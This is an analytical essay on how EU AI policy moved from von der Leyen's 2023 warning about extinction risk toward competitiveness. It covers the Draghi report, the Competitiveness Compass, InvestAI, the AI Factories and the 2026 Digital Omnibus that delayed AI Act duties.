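# The Draghi report, the 2024–2029 Commission agenda and Ursula von der Leyen's shift on AI

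## What had von der Leyen said about AI, and what did her 2024 programme change?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes the Union's laws and enforces many of them. Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been its president since December 2019, and her second term began in December 2024. In September 2023 she read the European Parliament a warning about human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). But in July 2024, in the programme on which she sought re-election, she treated AI mainly as a way to raise Europe's productivity and keep up with its competitors. Two later documents built on that programme. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024. In January 2025 the Commission issued its Competitiveness Compass, a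 plan for turning Draghi's report into EU measures.

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021, during von der Leyen's first term, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as social scoring. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes mostly require disclosure. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include large language models. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. When von der Leyen presented her new programme in July 2024, no company yet had to comply with the Act, which entered into force on 1 August and applies in stages.

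### The September 2023 speech

Every September, the Commission president sets out priorities before the Parliament in a State of the Union address. Von der Leyen (2023) devoted a long passage to AI in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 13 September 2023. She opened with benefits (better healthcare, higher productivity, help with climate change) and then turned to threats. She told the members that hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts had recently warned that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

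The Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, had written that sentence and announced it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement is one sentence long and proposes no policy.

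Von der Leyen proposed a global framework for AI with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

Guardrails meant the AI Act, which Parliament and governments were still negotiating. She urged them to adopt it quickly and move on to implementation. Under governance, she wanted a single system of supervision in Europe and a global panel modelled on the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would sit on the AI panel and report on the risks and benefits for humanity. Under the third pillar, guiding innovation, she announced that the EU would open its high-performance computers to AI start-ups to train their models. She said Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. She also wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles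 before it took effect. She wanted all of this to lead towards minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI.

In von der Leyen's 2023 speech, the danger of AI came first and set the tone, but the speech also made an offer to industry. The one new measure she could announce on her own account was computing power for start-ups, which is industrial policy. The guardrails were a law that the Commission had drafted two years before the extinction warning appeared, so they were not a response to it. The global panel was a proposal that depended on other governments. Any contrast with 2024 has to take the earlier offer to industry into account.

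In the same speech, a few minutes before the AI passage, von der Leyen told the Parliament that she had asked Draghi to prepare a report on the future of European competitiveness. Europe, she said, would do "whatever it takes" to keep its edge, borrowing the phrase with which Draghi had calmed the euro crisis in 2012. Her stated reason was that industry faced labour shortages, inflation and the difficulty of doing business just as the EU was asking companies to lead the move to clean energy. Draghi was to work out how Europe could stay competitive during that move. She mentioned AI twice in this section on the economy, as a challenge for the labour market and in a list of technologies that deserved EU money, but she did not connect Draghi's task to the extinction warning that followed.

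### The election year

Over the next ten months the pressure on von der Leyen came mostly from industry and from the right. On 20 February 2024, 73 business leaders from 17 sectors handed her *The Antwerp Declaration for a European Industrial Deal* (2024), and more than 1,300 organisations later added their support. The Antwerp Declaration made ten demands of the next Commission, including making competitiveness a strategic priority, cheaper energy, and, as the first legislative proposal of the new term, an "omnibus" to correct existing EU rules across the board. The signatories came largely from energy-intensive industries and complained about gas prices, American subsidies and paperwork. Their text has one line on digitalisation and does not mention AI.

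In April Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, published a report on the EU's single market, where goods, services, money and people are meant to move freely. Sheil (2025), in *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission*, a paper for the Parliament's research service, includes Letta's and Draghi's reports among the analyses that found the market still badly fragmented. Von der Leyen adopted Letta's idea of a savings and investments union, meant to keep European savings invested in European companies.

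The European elections followed in June 2024, with a turnout of 50.74%, according to the European Parliament (2024). The main groups' seat numbers changed as follows; the earlier numbers come from the Congressional Research Service's *The June 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024).

| Group | Position | Seats before | Seats in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | centre right | 176 | 188 |
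| Socialists and Democrats | centre left | 139 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe (earlier Identity and Democracy) | far right | 49 | 84 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | right | 69 | 78 |
| Renew Europe | liberal | 102 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | green and regionalist | 71 | 53 |

Liberals and Greens lost 43 seats between them. The EPP, von der Leyen's own political family, remained the largest group and gained twelve.

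The EPP (2024) set out ten priorities for the new term, with defence first, illegal migration second and competitiveness third. Under competitiveness, the party asked for less red tape, a deeper single market and better finance for small firms. AI does not appear in any of the ten, but in its election manifesto the EPP (2024) called for research on AI with both civilian and military uses.

On 18 July the Parliament re-elected von der Leyen by 401 votes to 284, according to its *Decision on the election of the President of the Commission* (2024). She needed 360. Her total matched the combined seats of the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals only by coincidence. Hoppe, in *All about von der Leyen + The role of the Greens*, estimated that some 40 members of those groups did not support her and that the Greens made up the loss. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen re-elected as head of EU institution*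 put the Green contribution at about 45 votes, and noted that her margin over the required majority in 2019 had been only nine.

She had to give each of these groups something, and Hoppe lists some of the concessions. The Socialists got a commissioner for housing. For the Greens, the deciding item was a 90% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. Members of the EPP and the liberals had pressed her on bureaucracy, and the EPP leadership counted 37 of its demands in the finished programme. None of the concessions Hoppe describes concerned AI safety. It seems that no group whose votes she needed made it a condition, which left her free to fit the subject around the rest of the programme.

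### AI in the July 2024 guidelines

Von der Leyen's programme, *Europe's Choice* (von der Leyen, 2024), appeared on the day of the vote. It set out political guidelines for 2024 to 2029 in 31 pages, under seven headings. The main passage on AI comes under the first heading, "A new plan for Europe's sustainable prosperity and competitiveness", in a subsection on boosting productivity through the diffusion of digital technology, meaning its spread through ordinary firms and public services rather than its invention. She argues that Europe is less competitive because it is less productive than its direct rivals, and that a central cause is that too few businesses use digital tools to develop new services and business models.

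In her 2024 programme, von der Leyen treated AI safety as already in hand and innovation as the work ahead. She wrote that Europe was "already leading the way on making AI safer and more trustworthy" and on tackling misuse. (The sentence begins "Through our Artificial Intelligence (AI)", evidently missing the word "Act".) Her next sentence was "We must now focus our efforts on becoming a global leader in AI innovation."

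Three promises follow:

- **AI Factories.** Within the first 100 days, AI start-ups and industry would get access to new supercomputing capacity tailored to their needs. This is the 2023 supercomputer initiative in a larger form, with new capacity on top of the existing machines and with established industry among the users.
- **An Apply AI Strategy.** The Commission would draw it up with member states, industry and civil society, to encourage new industrial uses of AI and to improve public services such as healthcare.
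- **A European AI Research Council.** It would pool Europe's resources in the way that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does for its member countries.

Only the second of these is strictly about diffusion. The computing centres and the research council serve people who build AI, so the passage sets a goal about inventing the technology under a heading about using it. Von der Leyen did not say whether use or invention mattered more.

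The guidelines also include plans for a European Competitiveness Fund, which would invest in strategic technologies "from AI to space", and a European Data Union Strategy, which would make it easier for companies to share the data that AI developers need. The research council closely resembles a proposal in the EPP Group's *Energy, jobs and competitiveness*, a list of priorities that calls for a "CERN" for AI to pool European resources and expertise. The list is undated, so it may be the source of von der Leyen's idea or a repetition of it. In the guidelines, she also said she intended to draw on Draghi's forthcoming report.

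Von der Leyen said even less about AI in her speech to the Parliament that morning, *Statement at the European Parliament Plenary by President Ursula von der Leyen* (2024). She named it twice, once among the technologies that Europe must make at home and once among the new pressures on working people. "The race is on", she told the members, referring to competitiveness in general.

### What remained of risk and enforcement

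The guidelines omit the extinction warning and the global panel. The closest they come to the second pillar of von der Leyen's 2023 speech is a remark about the United Nations in the foreign policy chapter, where she wrote that digital questions need strong safeguards and a new form of governance. She did not mention AI there, or in the passages on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

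The programme still covered several nearer risks. In the chapter on democracy, von der Leyen promised to deal with deepfakes that had affected elections and to ensure that the AI Act's transparency requirements took effect. This is the only mention of the Act by name in the 31 pages. In the social chapter, she planned to look at how digital technology, including management by AI, was changing work. At the start of the productivity subsection, she said the Commission would concentrate on implementing the previous term's digital laws before any new initiative. She named the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, but not the AI Act, which belongs to the same batch of laws.

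For this reason not everyone saw a retreat from regulation. Table.Briefings, the outlet for which Hoppe wrote, gave its article on the digital chapter a headline about implementation and enforcement. There is also an innocent explanation for the omission of extreme risk from the guidelines. The law von der Leyen had called for in 2023 now existed, a programme naturally focuses on what is left to do, and she said the guidelines were not an exhaustive work plan. This explanation fits the guardrails well but the panel less well, because an EU law could not create a global body, and in the guidelines she neither reported progress towards one nor repeated her call for it.

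### From a digital priority to a competitiveness priority

Other policy areas moved along with AI when the Commission reorganised its priorities for the second term. In the first term it had six. The European Green Deal, its climate programme, came first, followed by digital policy, under the title "A Europe fit for the digital age", and then the economy. The second-term Commission has seven priorities, and Sheil points out that none of them continues directly from the old six. Digital policy and the economy now fall largely under the new first priority, prosperity and competitiveness. Defence moved up to second place. The Green Deal no longer has its own heading, and its measures are spread over several of the new priorities.

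Still, the move matters for how officials and lobbyists argue about AI. Under a digital heading, a policy can aim both to protect people from a technology and to promote it, but under a competitiveness heading, they have to defend protection as a help to growth, or at least as no great hindrance. In an early example from the think tank cep, *The Political Guidelines 2024-2029 of the European Commission "von der Leyen II"*, De Petris, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the programme six weeks after the vote and recommended ways to carry it out. They put the AI Factories, the application strategy, the research council and the enforcement of digital laws under competitiveness. In the same chapter, they named the AI Act among the laws whose duties overlap with those of other EU rules, such as data protection law, and asked the Commission to consolidate and simplify them. Von der Leyen had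 promised only to test the whole body of EU law for overlaps and contradictions "while maintaining high standards", without singling out AI.

Business representatives welcomed the new order. In *Statement by President Stefano Mallia after the re-election of European Commission President*, Mallia (2024), speaking for the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, called it a significant shift and said that competitiveness and prosperity were "finally central priorities". Sheil places about half of the roughly 250 initiatives that the Commission had announced by August 2025 under the first priority, which supports Mallia's view. The plans for AI investment fall under that priority, along with Russian gas imports, carmakers' emission targets and the rules on securitisation.

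## What does the Draghi report say about AI?

Draghi published his report on 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after von der Leyen's re-election. Part A, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), sets out a strategy, and Part B, *In-depth analysis and recommendations* (2024), covers ten sectors and five cross-cutting policies. The European Commission describes the report as Draghi's "personal vision", so nothing in it was official policy. AI is not his main subject. He also writes at length about energy prices, clean technology and defence, and most of what he says about AI concerns Europe's lack of innovation.

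### From slow growth to AI

Draghi begins with how much smaller the EU economy is than that of the US. At 2015 prices, the gap in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) grew from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Part A also gives the gap adjusted for different price levels, which is 12%. Per person, the gap is larger because the EU has more people to share its output, but it has widened only from 31% to 34%, so most of it already existed in 2002.

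About 70% of the gap in GDP per person between the EU and the US comes from Europe's lower labour productivity (output per worker or per hour worked). European labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Draghi blames Europe's response to the internet, saying that it created few large technology companies and that its other companies were slow to adopt digital tools.

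His main evidence is a calculation that leaves out the main digital sectors (computer and electronics manufacturing, and the information and communication industries). Without them, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.6% in the EU. Even that small difference may not be real, because the European figure covers only ten countries, and growth across all 27 was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher. Draghi adds that the calculation may understate the role of digital technology, because it counts as non-digital the productivity gains that American banks, insurers and professional firms made by using it. For AI policy, the figures can support either building technology companies or helping ordinary firms use what others have built, and Draghi wants both.

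Draghi argues that Europe needs the extra productivity because it will soon have fewer workers. He cites projections that by 2040 the workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year. The EU has roughly 220 million people in work or looking for it, so that is a loss of about 0.9% a year. Productivity has grown by only about 0.7% a year since 2015, and if it continued at that rate, total output would fall slightly. Output could still grow a little in years when the workforce shrinks more slowly, which fits Draghi's conclusion that GDP would stay about constant until 2050. Europe would have to support more pensioners and pay for defence and clean energy out of that unchanged income.

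Draghi thinks AI has started another digital revolution, and that "a window has opened" for Europe to make up for the one it missed. He puts most of his hope in what he calls vertical AI (AI built for a particular industry) in industries where Europe is already strong. He cites estimated gains of USD 60–110 billion a year from AI in medicines and medical devices. AI could also help carmakers hold smaller stocks and bring new models to market faster. Energy companies already use AI in more than 50 ways, from maintaining the grid to forecasting demand.

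Draghi concedes that estimates of AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy "are still uncertain". His note on this point cites one of the more sceptical estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put the total gain at less than 1% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. That would barely change the sum above. Acemoglu relied on studies of AI tools far weaker than those of 2026, so his figure may well be too low, but Draghi does not offer an alternative. He has two decades of data linking slow growth to missed digital technology, but only examples from particular industries linking AI to faster growth.

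### Europe's position in 2024

Draghi's figures on who builds AI, most of them from Part B, put the EU a distant third.

| Measure | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational AI models developed since 2017 | 73% | 15% | not given; at most 12% |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | USD 68 billion | USD 15 billion | USD 8 billion |
| Share of world funding for AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |

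"Foundational models" is Draghi's term for what the AI Act calls general-purpose models. He names two European companies that build generative models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and says they need more money than European investors will give them. Europe does better in robotics. It hosts about 22% of the world's activity in autonomous robotics, and almost half of all suppliers of service robots are European.

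Draghi reports that 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, against a target of 75% by 2030. In 2023, 30% of large businesses used AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Draghi attributes this gap to the high fixed cost of adopting AI, which a large company can spread over more revenue. He argues that European firms stay small partly because national rules and taxes still divide the single market. If he is right, some of the most useful things the EU could do for AI adoption are single-market reforms that have little to do with AI.

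### The case against regulation

Draghi counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology. In Part A, he argues that many of them regulate companies' behaviour in advance to avert risks that may never arise. Only large companies, which are often American, can afford to comply, while young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

Draghi's most detailed evidence concerns data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 authorities to enforce it. In Part B he cites estimates that complying costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000, and a study in which EU companies cut the data they stored by 26% relative to comparable American firms. This handicaps anyone who wants to train AI on company data. He also warns that the GDPR overlaps with the AI Act and may contradict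 it, and refers readers to his chapter on governance for details. But that chapter's section on simplifying rules analyses the GDPR, sustainability reporting and packaging waste, not the AI Act.

Draghi calls the aims of both laws "commendable", but he concludes that the EU faces "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger upfront safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety, and lighter rules that encourage investment and innovation. He also says Europe should lighten the rules "without lowering consumer standards", which is hard to reconcile with that trade-off.

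There is little evidence that the AI Act itself held Europe back, because none of its duties applied yet when Draghi published his report. Companies may have held back in anticipation of the law, but Draghi does not show that they did. The American lead in models goes back to 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the law.

### What the computing-power threshold is for

Draghi's one specific complaint about the AI Act in Part A is that it imposes extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He does not explain what the threshold is for.

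Under the Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has especially powerful capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. Legislators chose this measure because developers can estimate it before they release a model, and because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. The dangers they list in the preamble include help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control.

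A developer may cross the threshold, but it must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology changes.

Draghi's report therefore presents the part of EU law closest to the extinction warning von der Leyen read out in 2023 as an example of a barrier to growth. His complaint is also weak. Legislators meant the threshold to cover the most advanced models, so it is not a flaw that some models exceed it. The complaint also doesn't fit his worry about small companies, because the companies that reach the threshold are mostly large American ones, with Mistral the most likely European exception. Draghi himself expects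 that training a next-generation model could soon cost USD 1 billion, an eighth of all the venture capital that went into AI in the EU in 2023. He does not make the better objection that a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, though he does ask for a fast review of the main AI rules, for example every three years.

### Which risks does he consider?

Draghi does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI in his strategy for closing the innovation gap, in Part B's section on computing and AI, or in his section on simplifying rules. He uses the word "existential" in the foreword to Part A, but to describe the challenge of low growth.

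Draghi takes the risk to workers seriously, and cites a survey in which almost 70% of respondents wanted governments to restrict AI to protect jobs. He warns that AI could undermine Europe's social model without a strong focus on skills, and he proposes training in response. He also worries that Europe will depend entirely on foreign AI, and that its industries will lose ground to competitors that adopt AI sooner.

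Von der Leyen had asked Draghi about competitiveness, not safety. Still, he recommends lighter regulation, and to judge that advice a reader needs to know what the rules protect as well as what they cost. In Part B he acknowledges the general problem, writing that the benefits of regulation are harder to quantify than the costs and that assessments of net cost hardly consider the benefits, but he does not apply this point to AI.

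### Remedies

Draghi proposes to put his main measures on AI into a new law, the EU Cloud and AI Development Act. Much of it concerns public computing power. The EU and its member states share a network of supercomputers, EuroHPC, and three of its machines rank in the world's top ten. So far, scientists have been their main users. In Part B, Draghi calls for more capacity to train and run AI models, and for links to private data centres. A start-up could get computing time in return for share options, royalties or dividends, which the centres would reinvest. Von der Leyen's earlier plan for AI Factories did not involve taking a stake in the companies that used them.

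The "EU Vertical AI Priorities Plan" would cover ten sectors:

- cars and self-driving
- advanced manufacturing and robotics
- energy
- telecoms
- agriculture
- aerospace
- defence
- environmental forecasting
- pharmaceuticals
- healthcare

Companies in a sector would pool their data to train shared models. In return they would get EU money, protection from competition enforcement, and some freedom to experiment. Draghi argues that the market will not do this without help. For example, engineers may need a digital copy of a factory, its robots and its processes, combined with an AI model, to find out whether the factory could make a new product. The factory's owner, the robot makers and the AI developers each have only part of what is needed. A "CERN-like AI incubator" would bring them together, and it would be much closer to industry than the research council von der Leyen had promised in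 July.

He also wants member states to harmonise their regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with some flexibility in the rules. The AI Act already requires every member state to have at least one. Draghi would use them to find out which rules get in the way.

Draghi thinks it is "too late" for Europe to build challengers to the largest American providers of cloud computing, the renting out of computing power and storage over the internet, and that trying would take money from areas where Europe has better prospects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the European market, and the largest European operator has 2%. He wants European companies to keep control of encryption and security for sensitive data, but otherwise favours low trade barriers with the US so that Europeans can get the latest American AI models and chips.

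### Objections to the diagnosis

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours innovation over strict competition policy, agrees with Draghi about what went wrong with Europe's productivity but disputes part of his competition policy. In *The Draghi Report*, ITIF welcomes his proposal to let companies defend a merger on the ground that it helps them innovate. But Draghi also wants strong enforcement of the Digital Markets Act against the largest platforms, which ITIF thinks will stifle innovation and antagonise the US. Since most of those platforms are American, the objection is partly about the effect on American companies.

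*Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes a more damaging criticism by arguing that Draghi and the Commission are spending on the wrong thing. The EuroHPC machines were designed for science and have no more than a few thousand of the graphics chips that AI training needs. Meta's most advanced centre reportedly has 600,000. At USD 30,000 each, those chips cost USD 18 billion, more than twice EuroHPC's whole budget for 2021–2027, and they are out of date in less than a year. Bruegel multiplies this by nine, the number of EuroHPC computers, to get USD 162 billion a year. Draghi never proposed building nine such centres, so the larger figure proves little, but EuroHPC's budget would not cover even one.

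Draghi and Bruegel also disagree about how much it will cost to train a leading model. Draghi expects USD 10 billion by the end of the decade, while Bruegel, extrapolating from the same research, gets USD 60 billion by 2030. Draghi does not cost his AI proposals separately. Bruegel says he asked for €100 billion for AI infrastructure, but that sum does not appear in his section on computing and AI.

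Bruegel argues that even with the hardware, a European developer would lack customers. Microsoft can put a new model into its office software and Google into its search engine, and the revenue pays for the training. Europe has no such companies, so its start-ups end up in partnerships with American ones. Bruegel would allow these partnerships and have Europe concentrate on smaller, specialised models that need far less computing power.

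That is close to Draghi's vertical AI, and his admission that some digital sectors are probably already "lost" shows that he does not want to compete everywhere. He and Bruegel still disagree about subsidies. Bruegel sees no need for public money in specialised models, because developers were already releasing more than a dozen an hour. But its examples include shopping and personal finance assistants, which do not depend on rival manufacturers sharing data. Draghi's case for public coordination in heavy industry is stronger than Bruegel allows, though Bruegel has the better argument about training general-purpose models on EuroHPC.

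The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, doubts this account. It argues that Europe's lag in AI has become a symbol of general decline, and that AI is now presented as the answer to problems as different as climate change and poor public services. It also notes that European politicians have made similar arguments before. In the 1970s and 1980s they called for investment in high technology for fear of Japan and the US, and in 1993 Jacques Delors, then the Commission's president, blamed the weak economy on too little of it. Draghi could reply that his productivity figures are more than a symbol, and that he admits AI's overall effect is uncertain. He has a weaker answer to AI Now's criticism that the claims about AI's social and environmental benefits are "largely asserted".

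AI Now also warns that public money for AI may end up with the American companies that already control computing power, data and access to customers. Events were already moving in that direction when Draghi's report came out. Four days earlier, on 5 September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Aleph Alpha, one of his two examples of a European model builder, was shifting from training its own models to helping other companies use AI.

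## What did the Competitiveness Compass do with Draghi's diagnosis?

Von der Leyen began to act on Draghi's report eight days after he published it. On 17 September 2024 she gave each nominee for her new Commission a mission letter setting out their tasks. In her letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish conservative she had nominated for technology, she repeated her three promises from July: AI Factories within 100 days, an Apply AI Strategy and a European AI Research Council (European Commission, 2024). She also took up Draghi's proposal for an EU Cloud and AI Development Act, crediting him by name. She wanted this law to increase Europe's computing capacity and provide "computational capital" to innovative small companies. She did not mention Draghi's suggestion that the public computing centres should get share options or royalties in return.

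Von der Leyen also asked Virkkunen to boost AI innovation, "making it safer and more trustworthy", so safety was still a goal. She did not name the AI Act, but it was one of the digital laws that Virkkunen had to implement in a "timely and predictable" way. Virkkunen also had to assess within a year whether those laws suited smaller companies, which left room to reopen the Act before most of it applied.

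### The Compass

The Commission adopted the Competitiveness Compass on 29 January 2025. Presenting it that day, von der Leyen (2025) called it "basically the translation of the Draghi report" with some of Letta's ideas added. Its three main parts come from Draghi: closing the innovation gap, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing dependence on other countries. The Compass is a work plan with no legal force. The Commission can carry out some of it alone, but for new laws it needs the Parliament and the member states.

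The European Commission's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) places AI under the innovation gap. It describes the AI Act as a framework that Europe has already achieved and says the focus "must now be" on industrial development. Von der Leyen had presented the two in the same order in July 2024. The Commission planned AI Factories and larger "gigafactories", the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Apply AI Strategy, a Data Union Strategy to make data easier to share, and a "CERN for AI".

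In her presentation, von der Leyen said the problem with AI was that only 13.5% of European companies used it. She did not mention the AI Act or any danger from AI. She also promised to cut the recurring cost of paperwork by 25% for all companies and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, which she expected to save more than €37 billion a year. But the first "omnibus", a bill that amends several laws at once, was to deal with sustainability reporting, not AI.

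### €200 billion, mostly from other people

Two weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, von der Leyen backed the plan with InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), this included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. AI News' *Ursula von der Leyen* (2025) quotes her as saying that the AI race "is far from over". She also described the meeting as the third summit on AI safety in just over a year, although the French hosts had called it an action summit.

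Companies and investors in a group called the EU AI Champions Initiative pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion. Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) puts the InvestAI part at €50 billion, as a top-up. The European Commission said that the initial money for the EU's share would come from existing programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe, but did not say how much. The EU budget would carry part of the risk to attract other investors, and member states could add money from their regional funds. InvestAI was therefore still a target when it was launched. In a review of the first year after Draghi's report, the Commission nevertheless listed "€200 billion mobilised for investment in AI" among its results, which makes the target sound like money already raised.

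The AI Factories had firmer support. The EU and its member states were putting €10 billion into them, and the Commission named the first seven in December 2024, well within von der Leyen's 100 days. It could move quickly because it had presented the scheme in January 2024, before her July programme and Draghi's report.

Each gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as an AI Factory. The Commission planned four gigafactories with a total of about 400,000 chips, fewer than the 600,000 that Bruegel reported for Meta's most advanced centre in 2024. At Bruegel's price of USD 30,000 per chip, each site's chips would cost USD 3 billion. The fund works out at €5 billion per site, which could cover the chips and much of the building, but not the replacement of the chips when they go out of date.

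In Paris, von der Leyen described the gigafactories, computing centres for training very large models, as "akin to a CERN for AI". She had earlier used the comparison for a research council, in her July programme, and Draghi had used it for an industrial incubator. The closest thing to the research council is RAISE, a virtual institute for scientists who use AI, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. Draghi's incubator, the project most closely tied to his argument about European industry, has no obvious successor.

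### From plans to measures

In April 2025 the Commission gathered its AI measures into the AI Continent Action Plan. Most were already in the Compass, but the plan gave more detail on how they would work. The AI Factories would get Data Labs, where companies could pool and share data securely. The European Digital Innovation Hubs, an existing network of advice centres, would focus on helping smaller companies adopt AI. Both ideas fit Draghi's points about scattered industrial data and the cost of adoption for small firms.

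The Apply AI Strategy followed on 8 October 2025. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, called it a plan to integrate AI into Europe's key industries. Pascarella (2025), in *EU Commission launches two new AI plans, seeking digital sovereignty*, counts 11 areas, and they include most of the ten industries on Draghi's list. This measure comes closest to his idea of vertical AI, or AI for particular industries, in which he had put most of his hope. The Commission gave it about €1 billion, again from existing programmes, but had announced twenty times as much for the gigafactories.

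Virkkunen went further than Draghi in favouring European suppliers. Open Future's *The European Commission presents the “Apply AI” Strategy* (2025) reports that she introduced a "Buy European AI" preference for public purchasing and wanted the EU to favour European open-source software. Draghi had mostly favoured low trade barriers with the US. In *Draghi*, Chimits (2026) sees a systematic preference for European producers as part of a wider change in EU economic policy, which now puts producers' interests ahead of consumers'. Such a preference could slow adoption by hospitals or small manufacturers that want the best AI available.

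The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, more than 20 months after the mission letter. The table pairs Draghi's main recommendations on AI with the measures that followed. The dates for proposals and strategies come from the European Commission's *Prosperity and competitiveness*, a list of its initiatives last updated on 2 July 2026.

| Draghi's recommendation | EU measure | State in 2026 |
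|---|---|---|
| More public computing power for AI | AI Factories and gigafactories | First seven Factories named in December 2024; gigafactory fund announced in February 2025 |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Law of the same name | Proposed on 3 June 2026 |
| AI plan for ten industries | Apply AI Strategy | Adopted in October 2025; not binding |
| Pooled industrial data | Data Union Strategy and Data Labs | Strategy adopted in November 2025; not binding |
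| Simpler data protection rules | Second part of the Digital Omnibus | Proposed in November 2025; not adopted by July 2026 |
| Lighter AI rules | Digital Omnibus on AI | In force since 27 July 2026 |

The strategies came first because the Commission could adopt them without anyone else's approval. Of the laws, only the one amending the AI Act is in force. The EU has therefore changed the AI Act, on which Draghi had little evidence, before data protection law, where his evidence was strongest.

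### The Digital Omnibus

Pressure to delay the AI Act grew during 2025. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked von der Leyen in an open letter to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which had pledged most of the money in Paris, organised the letter.

Draghi joined them on 16 September, at a Brussels conference marking the first anniversary of his report. SGH Warsaw School of Economics' *Draghi softens criticism of the European Commission* (2025) reports that he called the AI Act another source of uncertainty. He wanted the EU to pause the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until it better understood their drawbacks. His specific complaint a year earlier had been about the computing threshold for general-purpose models. The rules for those models already applied by September 2025,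 and he did not ask to pause them.

A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that overlaps between the AI Act and other laws were a bigger obstacle than the Act itself. If that is right, a pause might not help much. A medical device maker, for example, would gain little because it would face the same two sets of rules a year later.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The part on AI moved quickly. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records, members approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states followed on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first rules for high-risk systems would have applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters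 into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes, including these dates:

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
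| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The later date for sandboxes delays one of the tools Draghi wanted to use. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may now also open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

The official reasons for the delay were more practical than Draghi's. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new law itself, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden to late technical standards and late national preparations. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and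 August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules before they had any standard to follow, so even someone who thought the rules were good could have supported a postponement.

For Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the omnibus did too little. She argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only bought time. It is true that companies will still have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and have their systems assessed. But some of the changes will outlast the delay:

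- **Machinery.** The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission can add safety requirements under the machinery law instead.
- **Other products.** Where product law already gives equal protection, the Commission can switch off the matching duties in the AI Act.
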